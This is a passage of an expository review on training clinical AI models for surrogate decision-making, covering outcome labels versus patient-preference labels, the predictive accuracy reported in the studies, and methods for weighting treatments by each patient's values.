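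For labels like this, researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who improved than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random guessing would achieve 0.5, and ordering every such pair correctly would achieve 1.

The best models the studies reported had AUROCs from 0.42 to 0.94, with a mean of 0.78 and a median of 0.77. A typical best model would put about 78 in 100 pairs of patients in the right order. Balch and colleagues call the overall performance poor to moderate. Several studies found no meaningful relationship between the information available beforehand and what patients later reported.

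The paper also says that these models often compare favourably with human surrogates, who do only slightly better than chance, but the results can't be compared directly. The surrogates' 68% is the share of individual answers they got right, while AUROC measures how well a model orders pairs of patients. The surrogates were also predicting choices about life-saving treatment rather than knee scores. Counting only the best model from each study also makes the models look better.

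Another limitation of AUROC is that it depends only on the order of the predictions. A model's AUROC would not fall if it gave two patients a 90% and a 60% chance of improving when their true chances were 50% and 20%. The expected-utility formula uses the probabilities themselves, so it matters whether they are calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the patients given a 60% chance do improve. Only 24 of the 68 studies checked calibration. Balch and colleagues judged it good overall, and excellent in four of the 19 models with results for both standard measures.

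#### The best predictor is an earlier answer

When researchers ranked the inputs by importance, patients' own scores from before treatment came first or second. Age, sex, body mass index and other illnesses contributed less. These earlier scores are informative partly because people who start with worse scores have more room to improve.

This is a serious problem for the second step of the argument. Someone waiting for a knee replacement can fill in a questionnaire at the clinic, but Ms. P can't describe how she felt last week, and most emergency patients will have no recent questionnaire on file. Her children could answer for her, but that would bring back the surrogate errors the model was supposed to avoid. The average AUROC of 0.78 comes from people who could mostly supply the most useful input, so it probably overstates how well the method would work for people who can't.

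Only six of the 68 studies assessed fairness. One of them, by Simmons and colleagues, applied a guideline from US employment law, counting a model as fair if its performance differed by no more than 20% between groups. Results seldom fell outside that limit. They did so most often for ethnicity, which the researchers attributed to the small number of patients from some groups. In two other studies, Pfob and colleagues found that their models performed about as well without sociodemographic and ethnic information. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model can perform equally well overall and still do badly for a small group. Balch and colleagues suggest that a predictor built mainly on people's own reports of function and well-being might be fair, but say that developers would still have to test it.

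All 68 studies were retrospective, only one tested its model on outside data, and none examined whether the predictions changed anybody's care.

#### Newer models

Later reviews have found similar results. *A narrative review of the use of PROMs and machine learning* (Pruski, Willis and Withers, 2025) identified 73 studies that combined patient-reported measures with machine learning to predict results after treatment. *Machine learning in the development and application of patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs)* (Alanezi, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked only at surgery and found that no type of model consistently did best. Logistic regression, a simple and decades-old method, predicted about as well as neural networks. Perhaps more usefully for collecting labels, the review also found that adaptive questionnaires, which choose each question based on the previous answers, needed fewer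 questions than the full versions and measured patients' health about as accurately. Long surveys are one reason data sets in this field are small.

*Prediction of quality-of-life improvement after total hip arthroplasty* (Alagha, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) used data on 82,526 hip replacements from the Swedish national register to predict whether patients would report better health a year later. It measured health with the EQ-5D index and a separate scale on which people rate their general health. The best model's AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, depending on the definition of improvement.

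Much of the 0.97 probably comes from how improvement was defined. A patient had to gain at least 0.428 on an index whose top value, full health, is 1, so anyone who started above 0.572 could not count as improved, however well the operation went. A model can identify these patients from their starting score alone, and by the researchers' measure that score accounted for 95.8% of this model's predictive power. With a threshold of 0.196, which far more patients could reach, the AUC fell to 0.83. The choice of label affected the model's apparent quality more than the choice of algorithm did, since even logistic regression scored 0.95 at the higher threshold.

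Such predictions might guide the choice of breast reconstruction, for example. *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Reconstruction* (2025) describes a study in which Pfob and colleagues predicted women's satisfaction with their breasts two years after a mastectomy, with an AUC of 0.87. In a similar study with one year of follow-up, 30% of the women had a clinically meaningful fall in satisfaction. The researchers thought that a model could have identified these women beforehand and led to a different reconstruction, but this is still a conjecture because nobody knows how the same women would have felt after the other operation. Developers also have to choose how long after surgery to measure satisfaction, because the researchers found that different factors drove short-term and long-term satisfaction. A model trained on one-year scores might therefore favour a different operation from a model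 trained on later ones.

### Scores from patients and counts by staff

Hospitals and registers have traditionally recorded outcomes that staff can count, such as deaths and repeat operations. These are easy to collect and hard to dispute, but they can miss whether patients got what they had the operation for. Alagha and colleagues note that the success rates typically cited for hip replacement are 90% to 95%. In their data, 66.3% of patients gained at least 0.196 on the EQ-5D index, and only 51.7% improved meaningfully on both that index and their own rating of their general health.

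A 2021 experiment shows how much can depend on whether the patient or a clinician provides the label. Black patients in the United States report more pain from knee osteoarthritis than white patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same severity grade. One explanation was that something outside the knee, such as stress, caused the extra pain. Another was that the standard grade, which researchers had developed decades earlier in white British populations, missed physical damage that causes pain.

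A group of US researchers trained a neural network on knee X-rays, using each patient's reported pain as the label instead of the radiologist's grade. They trained it on 25,049 images from 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 images from another 1,295. In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on the KOOS scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade narrowed this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction narrowed it by 43%, to 6.1 points. Much of the pain that the grade didn't explain seems to come from something visible in the knee.

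A model trained to reproduce the radiologists' grades would have missed the same damage. But the benefit of training on the patients' labels depended partly on the diversity of the patients. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network explained about 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the standard grade did. With diverse training sets of the same size, the average was 4.9 times.

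The choice of measure could considerably affect who gets a knee replacement, because patients with worse grades are more likely to get one. In a simulation, using the network's severity measure instead of the grade doubled the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery, from 11% to 22%. However, the study couldn't show that these patients would benefit, because the network was trained on pain recorded around the time of the X-ray, not after surgery. Its measure explained 16% of the variation in pain between patients, against 10% for the radiologists' grade, which was enough to reveal a flaw in the grading system but left most of the variation unexplained.

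### Models rewarded for survival

Patients in intensive care often can't give ratings, so developers there rely on outcomes that staff record. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the standard test case. Doctors treating it have to keep adjusting intravenous fluids and vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. Some researchers use reinforcement learning to guide these adjustments. The model learns a policy, or a rule for what to do in each situation, that earns the highest total reward, and the reward serves as the outcome label.

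In the most common design, the model gets a fixed reward at the end if the patient survives, an equal penalty if the patient dies, and nothing at earlier steps. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe two drawbacks in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*. The model gets no feedback along the way, and it gets the same reward for a survivor who goes home well as for one who will depend on a ventilator. Other designs add points for improvements in organ function, blood lactate or vital signs. These give more frequent feedback, but someone has to decide how much weight each measurement gets, and the resulting policies are sensitive to those weights.

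Tan and colleagues tried to learn the reward from discharge summaries, which doctors write when a hospital stay ends. They used 25,370 intensive care stays at one US hospital. A large language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each summary and scored the patient's course from 1 to 5.

| Score | What the language model was looking for |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sudden or early death that better treatment might have prevented |
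| 2 | Death after a long or largely irreversible decline |
| 3 | Survival with very poor results, such as new dependence on dialysis |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery and continuing illness |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

Whenever one patient's history scored higher than another's, the researchers treated the pair as a preference for the first. They then trained a second model to assign a reward to each four-hour step, so that histories with higher scores would earn more in total. If R(*i*) is the total for history *i*, the model takes the probability that *i* ranks above *j* to be:

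P(*i* above *j*) = exp(R(*i*)) / (exp(R(*i*)) + exp(R(*j*)))

Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the pairs. The researchers gave more weight to pairs with a wide gap in score and to summaries that described the sepsis treatment in detail. They then trained a treatment policy on the learned reward and compared it with policies trained on the older designs.

The learned reward followed recovery more closely than the survival reward did. Its correlation with days spent alive and without organ support in the first week was 0.48, compared with 0.38 for the survival reward. For a score based on where patients went after discharge, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.41. The second comparison is weaker evidence than the figures suggest, because the summaries included the patient's discharge destination and the language model's instructions explained how to interpret it.

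Patients tended to come off organ support sooner when their doctors' doses had been closer to the new policy. Closeness to the new policy was linked with survival about as strongly as closeness to the older policies was. The pattern was similar but weaker among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. These are associations, as Tan and colleagues stress, and doctors give larger doses to patients who are getting worse.

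The "preferences" in the paper's title are the language model's rankings of patient histories, and no patient or relative expressed any of them. Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries and agreed with the model almost as well as they agreed with one another (weighted kappa of 0.910 against 0.917). So the model seems to apply this scale as a doctor would, but the test couldn't show whether patients would rank the five categories in the same order.

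Some patients would certainly disagree with the scale's order. Every death ranks below every survival, including survival with a catastrophic and irreversible brain injury. Ruth might accept that, but Martin would rather die than live with severe cognitive disability. A sudden death also ranks below a prolonged one, although plenty of people hope to die quickly. And the instructions strongly favoured a 3 for a patient who went into hospice care, so somebody who got the comfort care she had asked for would count among the worst results short of death. The scale is a reasonable attempt to grade how well sepsis treatment worked, but it assigns the same utilities to everybody, and a policy trained on it would apply them to patients who disagree.

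Other developers make the doctors' role explicit. In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues held sessions with intensive care doctors at two hospitals to work out which criteria influence their decisions to continue or withdraw life support. The researchers hope to make those decisions more consistent. A model built this way isn't trained on what patients want or how they fare, and its name doesn't imply that it is.

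### Best interests and patients without settled wishes

The bridging premise matters only if the surrogate has to decide as the patient would have. Under the best-interests standard, a forecast of survival, pain and function is relevant even if it doesn't show what the patient would have chosen. Outcome labels therefore fit this standard much better, although someone still has to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one.

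Weissglass and colleagues make a related argument for preference predictors. They grant, for the sake of argument, what they consider an implausibly strong form of the objection that such models rely on impersonal information. They argue that predictors could still make best-interests decisions quicker, more accurate and more consistent. Their reply to the objection seems right, since a doctor who quotes a survival rate is already using data from strangers, and few people think this disrespects the patient. It's less clear what "accurate" means, because people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about what is best.

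Best-interests decisions are common in intensive care, so Weissglass and colleagues expect the benefits to be substantial. They also call this use a "safe harbour", a relatively uncontroversial setting where developers could answer the technical questions before anyone relied on a predictor for substituted judgement. The same reasoning supports starting with outcome models, whose forecasts researchers can check. But where courts put substituted judgement first, evidence about a patient's wishes can turn a best-interests decision into one of substituted judgement.

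Young children are the clearest candidates for outcome labels, because they have never had settled wishes about medical treatment. In *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026), Dominic Wilkinson, Julian Savulescu and Brian Earp ask whether a model could instead predict the views of the adult a child will become. They start with Hannah, a patient based on a British case from 2008. She was 12 and had heart failure, a side effect of her treatment for leukaemia. She refused a heart transplant, knowing that she would probably die within months without it, and insisted she wouldn't change her mind. The real Hannah later changed her mind, had the transplant, and at 18 said she was glad.

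A predictor could address two questions about a patient like Hannah: what she would decide as an adult if she could travel back in time and make the choice, and whether she will be glad of the decision that others made. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that most available evidence bears on the second question, and that the answers can differ because treatment may change the person who is asked. An adult patient's judgment of her childhood treatment is an outcome label because she makes it after the treatment and is rating the result.

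They conclude that such predictions can't support substituted judgement for children. An adult who loses capacity has a claim to control what happens to her later, because she already had plans and values. The future Hannah doesn't exist yet and has no similar right to overrule the present Hannah, especially if she will exist only because doctors overruled the present Hannah. What the future Hannah would think is still good evidence about Hannah's best interests, but it isn't conclusive, because she might grow up to endorse a worthless cancer remedy.

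The approach looks most promising for adolescents, who can answer questions about what matters to them. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt it would work for very young children, because much can still shape their values and there is little personal information to learn from. For a baby, that leaves more basic outcomes, such as survival, pain and later function. They also think it is probably inappropriate to predict the autonomous preferences of children who will never gain capacity. These children will never become autonomous adults who could confirm the prediction, so decisions should rest on their best interests, including what they like and dislike now.

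Even for adolescents, the labels would come from a skewed group, because only patients who survive can later say whether a decision was right. If Hannah had died at 13, nobody could have asked her at 18 whether refusing the transplant had been right. Adults' quality-of-life scores a year after intensive care have the same gap.

It would also be hard to say how good such a model needs to be. The surrogates' 68% accuracy is a benchmark for a predictor for adults, but there is no equivalent for children, because parents and doctors aren't trying to guess a child's future wishes. Wilkinson and colleagues find it difficult to say whether a prediction of those wishes that was right 80% of the time would be better than an ordinary judgement of Hannah's best interests. Measuring accuracy would also be slow, since researchers who predicted what a five-year-old will think at 18 would have to wait 13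 years to check.

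## The case for training on both and weighting outcomes by each patient's values

A forecast of outcomes does not show how much each outcome matters to the patient, and a record of her choices can go out of date when the odds change. Training on both kinds of label could solve both problems, but only if developers combine them correctly.

### Two meanings of "both"

The simplest approach is to train one model to minimise a mixture of two errors:

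λ × preference error + (1 − λ) × outcome error

The preference error measures how far the model's outputs are from what patients chose, and the outcome error measures how far those outputs are from what happened to patients. The designer picks λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1.

Ruth and Martin each have a 70% chance of surviving on life support, but Ruth wants it and Martin refuses it. Suppose a model can tell them apart and gives each a single score for how strongly it recommends life support. Ruth's preference label is 1 and Martin's is 0, and the outcome label is 1 for survival and 0 for death. If training minimises a weighted sum of the squared errors on the two labels, with weight λ on preference and 1 − λ on outcome, the best score is λ × preference + (1 − λ) × 0.7. With λ at 0.5, Ruth scores 0.85 and Martin 0.35. With λ at 0.2, Martin's score rises to 0.56, and a hospital that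 treats everyone above 0.5 would give him the life support he refused. His score rises only because the designer gave preferences less weight, and the same weight applies to every patient. The score is also hard to interpret, because it is neither his chance of surviving nor the chance that he would agree to treatment.

A model with separate outputs for the patient's choice and survival avoids this problem, even if its developers train it on the mixed objective. λ then only affects how much the training concentrates on each task.

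The other way to use both labels is to learn something different from each. Developers use outcome labels to learn what each treatment is likely to do, and preference labels to learn how much each patient cares about each result. They combine the two only when they calculate a recommendation. This matches the expected-utility formula, which keeps probabilities and utilities separate. It also deals with Martin's outdated refusal, because developers can update the forecast without changing his values.

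### From a questionnaire to a treatment

Researchers who study several outcomes often add them into a composite outcome, with the same weights for every patient. Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, give an example of why shared weights can fail. Epilepsy drugs can control seizures well enough for a person to drive, but they can also cause drowsiness and poor concentration. A college student in a city might give up driving to keep a clear head for studying, then decide to drive again after moving to the suburbs. No fixed weighting of seizures against side effects would suit this student at both times, or suit every patient with epilepsy.

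Butler, Laber and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, proposed estimating the weights separately for each patient. It would be easier to ask people for a number, but Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021), in *Precision Medicine*, a set of lecture notes that explains the method, consider this unfeasible without special training. Butler and colleagues therefore infer the weight from answers to simpler questions. In Zhong and Wang's notation, the method works like this:

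1. The patient answers a questionnaire. *W*ⱼ is 1 if she answers "yes" to question *j* and 0 if she answers "no".
2. Software estimates her hidden preference *H*, a number that is higher the more she cares about efficacy compared with side effects. It assumes that someone with preference *h* answers "yes" to question *j* with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*h*))). Here *a*ⱼ reflects how often people say "yes" in general, and *b*ⱼ reflects how strongly the answer depends on the preference. The software estimates *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ from everyone's answers, then works out which values of *h* fit this patient's.
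3. The function Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, converts *H* into a weight between 0 and 1. An *H* of 0 gives a weight of 0.5, and an *H* of 0.52 gives about 0.7.
4. A separate model, trained on outcome labels, predicts two results for each treatment: its efficacy *F*, and its tolerability *S*, which is higher when side effects are milder.
5. The software recommends the treatment with the highest expected utility *U*:

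U = Φ(H)F + (1 − Φ(H))S

Butler and colleagues applied the method to data from CATIE, a trial that randomly assigned people with schizophrenia to one of four newer "atypical" antipsychotics or an older one, perphenazine. Participants had answered ten yes-or-no questions about their attitudes to medication, and the researchers used nine of them. The atypical drugs tended to do better on symptoms, and perphenazine tended to do better on side effects. The weighted recommendations fell in between. So there was a trade-off between symptoms and side effects to weigh, but nobody treated patients according to the recommendations to see whether they were happier with the results.

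#### What a weighted sum can represent

Adding up weighted outcomes assumes that every extra unit of efficacy is worth the same to the patient, which often isn't true. Butler and colleagues proved that even then, some weight leads to the right choice between two treatments, as long as the patient would always prefer one that is better on both outcomes. The weight needed may vary with the patient's circumstances.

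The condition in that proof can fail in intensive care. Suppose the two outcomes are survival and good recovery. Life support gives Martin a 70% chance of survival and a 20% chance of good recovery, while comfort care gives him no chance of either. Life support is better on both outcomes, so the AI would recommend it whatever the weights, and Martin's view that severe disability is worse than death can't change the recommendation.

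Developers could fix this by replacing "good recovery" with "avoiding life with severe disability". Life support then scores 0.7 for survival and 0.5 for avoiding disability, and comfort care scores 0 and 1. Life support is better only for patients whose weight on survival exceeds about 0.42. The utilities given earlier for Ruth and Martin correspond to weights of about 0.63 and 0.38, so each gets the treatment they want. But developers have to think of the right outcomes before anyone answers a question. If they leave out the one Martin cares about, even a perfect estimate of his weight on survival won't help him.

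### How a poor questionnaire leads to the wrong treatment

Suppose treatment A has an efficacy of 0.8 and a tolerability of 0.3, and treatment B has an efficacy of 0.5 and a tolerability of 0.7. If *w* is the patient's weight on efficacy, A is worth 0.8*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) and B is worth 0.5*w* + 0.7(1 − *w*). The treatments are worth the same when *w* is 4/7, or about 0.57.

| Weight on efficacy | Value of A | Value of B | Better treatment |
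|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.64 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | B |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.56 | A |

A patient whose true weight is 0.7 should have A. But suppose her questionnaire has only a few vague questions, which people with very different values answer the same way. Her answers then give little information about her values, and the best estimate of her weight is close to the average for all patients, say 0.5. The software therefore recommends B, which is worth 0.56 by her own values, when A is worth 0.65.

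The same questionnaire doesn't harm a patient whose true weight is 0.3, because B is right for him anyway. The mistakes affect people whose true weights are on the other side of 0.57 from the average patient's, and these are the people developers would personalise treatment for in the first place.

Recruiting more patients wouldn't solve this. A hospital with a million records would still give this patient B if its questionnaire had only three bad questions. Butler and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, adding patients brings the method closer to the best rule that the existing questionnaire allows. The method can do as well as if it knew every patient's preference only if the number of questions grows too.

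### The assumption that connects the two models

The method multiplies a patient's expected weight by a treatment's expected results. This is correct only if weights and results are unrelated among patients who look the same in the data. Formally, the method assumes that the preference *H* is independent of the treatment received and of the outcomes, given the patient's recorded characteristics and questionnaire answers. This means that if researchers already know a patient's characteristics and answers, learning her exact preference must not help them predict which treatment she got or how well it worked.

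Patients' behaviour can easily break this assumption. Suppose a group of patients has identical records and answers. Half put a weight of 0.9 on efficacy, take every pill and get a benefit of 0.8. The other half put a weight of 0.1 on efficacy, skip doses to avoid side effects and get a benefit of 0.2. The true average of weight times benefit is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 2 = 0.37. The method multiplies the average weight of 0.5 by the average benefit of 0.5 and gets 0.25, so it understates what the drug's efficacy is worth to this group by about a third.

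The assumption can also fail because of how treatments are chosen. For example, patients who dread side effects may talk their doctors into milder drugs. Random assignment in a trial prevents that, but participants can still skip doses. Patient-reported outcomes add another risk, because someone who hates nausea may rate the same nausea as worse than other patients would.

Researchers can reduce the problem in two ways. They can ask patients enough good questions that little of the preference stays hidden, or they can assume only that preference is independent of the treatment received and model how outcomes vary with preference. The second approach requires a more complicated model, which researchers would have to get right without observing preference directly.

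### What the simulations show

Butler and colleagues dealt with a single decision between two treatments. *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to a series of decisions and more than two outcomes. Its method, LUQ-Learning, gives each patient a set of weights that add up to 1. It works out the best final treatment first and then the best earlier one, assuming the later choice will be a good one.

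The researchers tested it on simulated patients modelled on BEST, a trial of treatments for chronic low back pain. The simulated patients answered 12 questions by choosing between two scenarios, ranked three outcomes by importance, and rated their satisfaction with treatment from 1 to 7. The table shows how much four ways of choosing treatment improved on random assignment within the trial's rules. The units are points on a 10-point scale, weighted by each patient's true values.

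| How the rule chose treatments | 600 patients | 4,800 patients |
|---|---|---|
| With each patient's true weights | 0.190 | 0.303 |
| With weights that LUQ-Learning estimated | 0.177 | 0.288 |
| With equal weights for everyone | 0.171 | 0.277 |
| To maximise patients' final satisfaction rating | 0.116 | 0.341 |

With 600 patients, estimating how much weight each patient gave each outcome gained 0.006 points over weighting all outcomes equally. Knowing the true weights gained only 0.019. Better questionnaires could hardly have helped these patients, because in this simulation their values rarely made much difference to which treatment was best for them.

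The last row is more surprising. With 4,800 patients, a rule that ignored the questionnaire and maximised final satisfaction beat every other rule, including the one that had the true weights. This was possible because the rule with the true weights still had to estimate the treatments' effects. A satisfaction rating is an outcome label, but the researchers simulated it to depend on each patient's own weighted results, so it already reflected the weights. Real ratings also reflect things like how kind the staff were. The result still suggests that with enough patients, one good overall question after treatment might replace a long questionnaire before it. That question wouldn't help with patients who die or can't answer.

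Accurate weights mattered much more in a second simulation, modelled on the schizophrenia trial, in which the two outcomes conflicted strongly. With 200 patients, the rule with true weights gained 3.83 over random assignment, LUQ-Learning gained 3.27 and Butler and colleagues' method gained 2.37. The older method missed 38% of the possible gain because it estimated the weights poorly.

This fits an earlier result from Schuler and Hatfield (2016), who combined trial results for three colorectal cancer chemotherapy regimens with the preferences of different classes of patients. In their simulations, weighting by preference was most useful when patients' values varied widely and the treatments were similarly effective. If one treatment is far better than the others, it will rank first under almost any set of weights.

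Zitovsky and colleagues also tested their method with a wrong assumption about how preferences vary across the population. With 600 patients, its error in estimating weights was about five times as large, and adding more patients barely reduced the error. LUQ-Learning still did slightly better than equal weights, but a developer can't rely on a larger data set to correct a bad model of what people want.

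Zhong and Wang's version, from October 2026, handles several decisions with more than two treatments each and lets a patient's preference change between decisions. It also accepts questions with more than two possible answers. It learns a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits that ends in a recommendation. With 1,000 simulated patients and two treatments, it picked the best treatment 96.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for Butler and colleagues' method.

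That comparison favors the new method, because the correct answers in the simulation came from a tree-shaped rule, which is the kind the method searches for. In a harder test with two decisions, the method made both correctly for 91.6% of patients when the correct rule was tree-shaped and 81.6% when it wasn't.

A more basic problem is that in the simulation's single-decision tests, the best treatment depended only on the patient's characteristics. The researchers adjusted the simulated outcomes so that this treatment was better by a fixed amount, whatever weight the patient gave to efficacy. Two patients who differed only in their values therefore always had the same best treatment. The tree also split patients by their characteristics, and used the questionnaire only to score past results during training. The 96.6% result shows that the method can recover a rule when preferences affect how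 researchers score the outcomes, but not that it would treat Ruth and Martin differently, which is the main reason to want it.

All the 2026 evidence for preference-weighted treatment rules comes from simulated patients. The real BEST trial may offer better evidence. It enrolled 1,014 people at 12 clinical centres between 2022 and 2024, according to *Biomarkers for Evaluating Spine Treatment*, a page from UNC CSCC, the trial's coordinating centre at the University of North Carolina. Researchers could fit the weights on some of these participants, then check whether the others did better by their own stated priorities when their assigned treatment happened to match the recommendation.

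### Inferring the weights from what clinicians do

Most hospital records contain no questionnaire about values, but they do contain treatment decisions. Luckett, Laber and Kosorok (2017), in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, try to infer patients' weights from those decisions. They assume that clinicians try to maximise each patient's utility and roughly succeed. The published version describes clinicians' decisions as a "(noisy) surrogate for patient preferences".

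The main example is bipolar disorder, in which antidepressants can relieve depression but may trigger mania. The method first estimates how each treatment affects both outcomes. It then tries many weights, works out which treatment would be best for each patient under each weight, and compares those treatments with what clinicians prescribed. It keeps the weight that best explains their decisions, while allowing clinicians to be right more often for some kinds of patient than others. If doctors usually prescribed A in the earlier example, the method would give efficacy a weight above 0.57.

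This can work well when clinicians' mistakes are random. Kosorok and colleagues report a simulation with 100 patients in which clinicians chose the best treatment 80% of the time. The learned rule scored 1.88 out of a possible 1.90, compared with 1.14 for the clinicians. When clinicians were right only 60% of the time, the rule scored 1.75 and the clinicians 0.39. In that case, though, a rule that ignored the less important outcome did just as well, with 1.77.

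Real clinicians may make systematic mistakes. Suppose patients on average give efficacy a weight of 0.4, but their doctors act as if it were 0.8 because they see relapses and don't live with the side effects. The doctors prescribe A, so the method infers a weight above 0.57, attributes it to the patients, and estimates that nearly all of them got the best treatment for their values, when nearly all of them got the wrong one. Researchers could discover the mistake only by asking the patients, because the treatments and outcomes wouldn't reveal it. The earlier finding that resuscitation orders often differ from patients' expressed preferences is good reason to worry about this near the end of life.

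Luckett and colleagues let the weight vary between patients, but only according to recorded characteristics. Ruth and Martin have the same age, illness and scans, so they would get the same weight.

#### Learning from overrides

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes using clinicians' overrides of software recommendations as another source of their preferences. Clinicians override 46% to 96% of automated medication alerts, depending on the study, and developers usually treat this as a failure. Singh and colleagues, who work at the company Altitude, want to treat each override as a comparison in which the clinician judged another action better for the patient than the one the software recommended.

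Their example is a 67-year-old with heart failure for whom the software recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of going into hospital. An inexperienced nurse practitioner refers the patient to a cardiologist instead, because he has never started anyone on the drug. If many clinicians do this, a simple model will learn that the drug is a bad idea. Singh and colleagues would therefore give more weight to skilled clinicians. They model the probability that a clinician prefers action *a*′ to the recommendation *r* as:

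P(*a*′ over *r*) = σ(β(κ) × [R(*s*, *a*′, *c*) − R(*s*, *r*, *c*)])

Here *s* is the patient's condition, *c* is the payment contract the clinic works under, and κ (kappa) is the clinician's skill in that area, from 0 to 1. The model has to learn R, the value of an action. The function σ turns any number into a probability. β(κ) grows with skill, so a skilled clinician's override changes R more. Singh and colleagues haven't yet published results.

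This formula accounts for the payment contract but not separately for the patient's values. The same referral can be worth more under one contract than another, although a patient would presumably want the same advice however her insurer pays. Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types: missing information about the patient, clinical disagreement, lack of time or staff, local protocol, and lack of skill. A patient's refusal isn't one of them and would probably have to count as missing information.

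The skill estimate could make this worse, because the system rates clinicians as more skilled when its current model predicts their decisions well. If a doctor often changes the plan because her patients object, her decisions would be hard to predict from their charts, so the system might rate her as less skilled and learn less from her. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the related danger that their method will amplify any bias skilled clinicians share.

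As a safeguard, they would check the finished model against patients' outcomes and reject it if the actions it favours are associated with worse results. They keep outcomes out of the training objective because they think mixing outcomes with clinicians' judgements would contaminate both. This is another reason to avoid the λ approach, and a fairly good one, since developers can't use outcomes as an independent check on a model that has already trained on them. But they mostly have in mind outcomes such as hospital admissions and blood pressure, so the check could catch bad medicine but couldn't detect when a patient didn't want a medically sound treatment.

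ClinAlign, which trains medical language models on preference examples that physicians have verified, has the same limitation. Physicians are the right people to verify that an answer is accurate and safe, but their approval is much weaker evidence of how much pain a particular patient would accept for another year of life. Clinicians are a good source for the probabilities in the expected-utility formula, but these methods also take the utilities from clinicians.

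### Alternatives to a single set of weights

A system doesn't need a single weight for each patient. *Inverse Preference Elicitation for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* describes a method for finding the range of weights over which each treatment is the best choice. Between A and B, A would be best for weights above 0.57 and B for weights below it. Ms. P can't fill in a questionnaire, and her children would struggle to put a number on how much she valued efficacy. But they might be able to judge whether her weight was above or below a threshold, especially if the threshold was far from what they thought she would say.

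LUQ-Learning can also account for uncertainty about the weights. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a patient's weight on efficacy is 0.6 and a 40% chance that it is 0.2. Her average weight is 0.44, so the standard version recommends B. Zitovsky and colleagues also describe a "modal" version, which recommends the treatment most likely to be best, here A, and a "robust" version, which compares the treatments' worst plausible cases and recommends B. The modal choice seems unwise for this patient because A is better by only 0.02 if her weight is 0.6, but worse by 0.26 if it is 0.2.

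Another option, which Zhong and Wang suggest as a future direction, is to recommend a set of treatments and let the patient choose. The set would contain every "non-dominated" treatment, meaning one for which no alternative is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one. It would exclude a treatment with an efficacy of 0.4 and a tolerability of 0.6, because B is better on both.

A set can also keep options that a weighted sum would never recommend. Treatment D, for example, might have an efficacy of 0.62 and a tolerability of 0.48. Neither A nor B beats it on both outcomes, yet for every possible weight, either A or B has a higher total. Someone who wants the most effective treatment with a tolerability of at least 0.45 would choose D. Somebody still has to choose from the set, however. This is an advantage when the patient is awake, but a drawback when she is unconscious,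 because the decision goes back to her surrogate. Luckett and colleagues also point out that such methods don't estimate what an individual patient values.

#### Choosing which questions to ask

If the weights matter and long questionnaires are a burden, it makes sense to ask only the questions whose answers could change the treatment. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, October 2026) presents a way to do this. Its example compares two kinds of drug for Parkinson's disease, levodopa and dopamine agonists, on 13 outcomes, including tremor, hallucinations, sleep and freezing while walking.

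The system shows a clinician two complete sets of outcomes for a patient of a given age, sex and length of illness, and asks which is better. From the answers, it learns to predict which of any two sets clinicians would prefer. It applies these predictions to patients' likely outcomes on each drug to estimate the probability that a result on one drug would be preferable to a result on the other. It then selects the next question by predicting which one would most reduce the uncertainty in that probability. Earlier methods aimed to learn as much as possible about preferences in general, including trade-offs that patients would never face with either drug. In tests on partly simulated data from a real group of patients, the new method estimated treatment effects more accurately and chose better treatments with the same number of questions.

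The answers still come from clinicians, and the model represents an average clinician, so if patients disagreed, the system would efficiently learn clinicians' values instead of theirs. The estimated probability can also fail to reflect the size of a loss. A drug that makes nine in ten patients slightly better off and kills the tenth could score close to 90%, although many people would refuse that gamble.

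Neither problem affects how it chooses questions, and developers could use the same method with patients. For a patient deciding between A and B, the useful question is whether she would give up 0.4 of tolerability to gain 0.3 of efficacy. If she would, her weight on efficacy is above 0.57 and she should have A. Finding out whether that weight is 0.7 or 0.9 would take more of her time and lead to the same prescription.

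## The case for asking patients earlier instead of predicting

Some critics of preference predictors think the effort should go into asking patients about trade-offs while they can still answer, and that the choice of training label is a side issue. Even with the right label, a model can only estimate what Ms. P would have decided about dialysis, whereas a conversation two years earlier might have produced her actual decision. Earp and colleagues quote one of these critics, Mertes, who compares the advance directive to a "simple hammer" that would have done the job more efficiently.

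### Marchegiani's dilemma

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), Beatrice Marchegiani of the University of Oxford directs this criticism at the P4, the proposed language model fine-tuned on one patient's writings and records. She says a P4's answer should match what the patient would have chosen and rest on beliefs and values that the patient herself expressed. The second requirement reflects the aim of building P4s without relying on data from strangers.

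The P4 is unnecessary if the patient's data contain evidence that bears directly on the decision, because her family and doctors would do better to look at that evidence. Without such evidence, the P4 relies on other people's views, as Starke and Jox warned, so it is unhelpful and may mislead the family.

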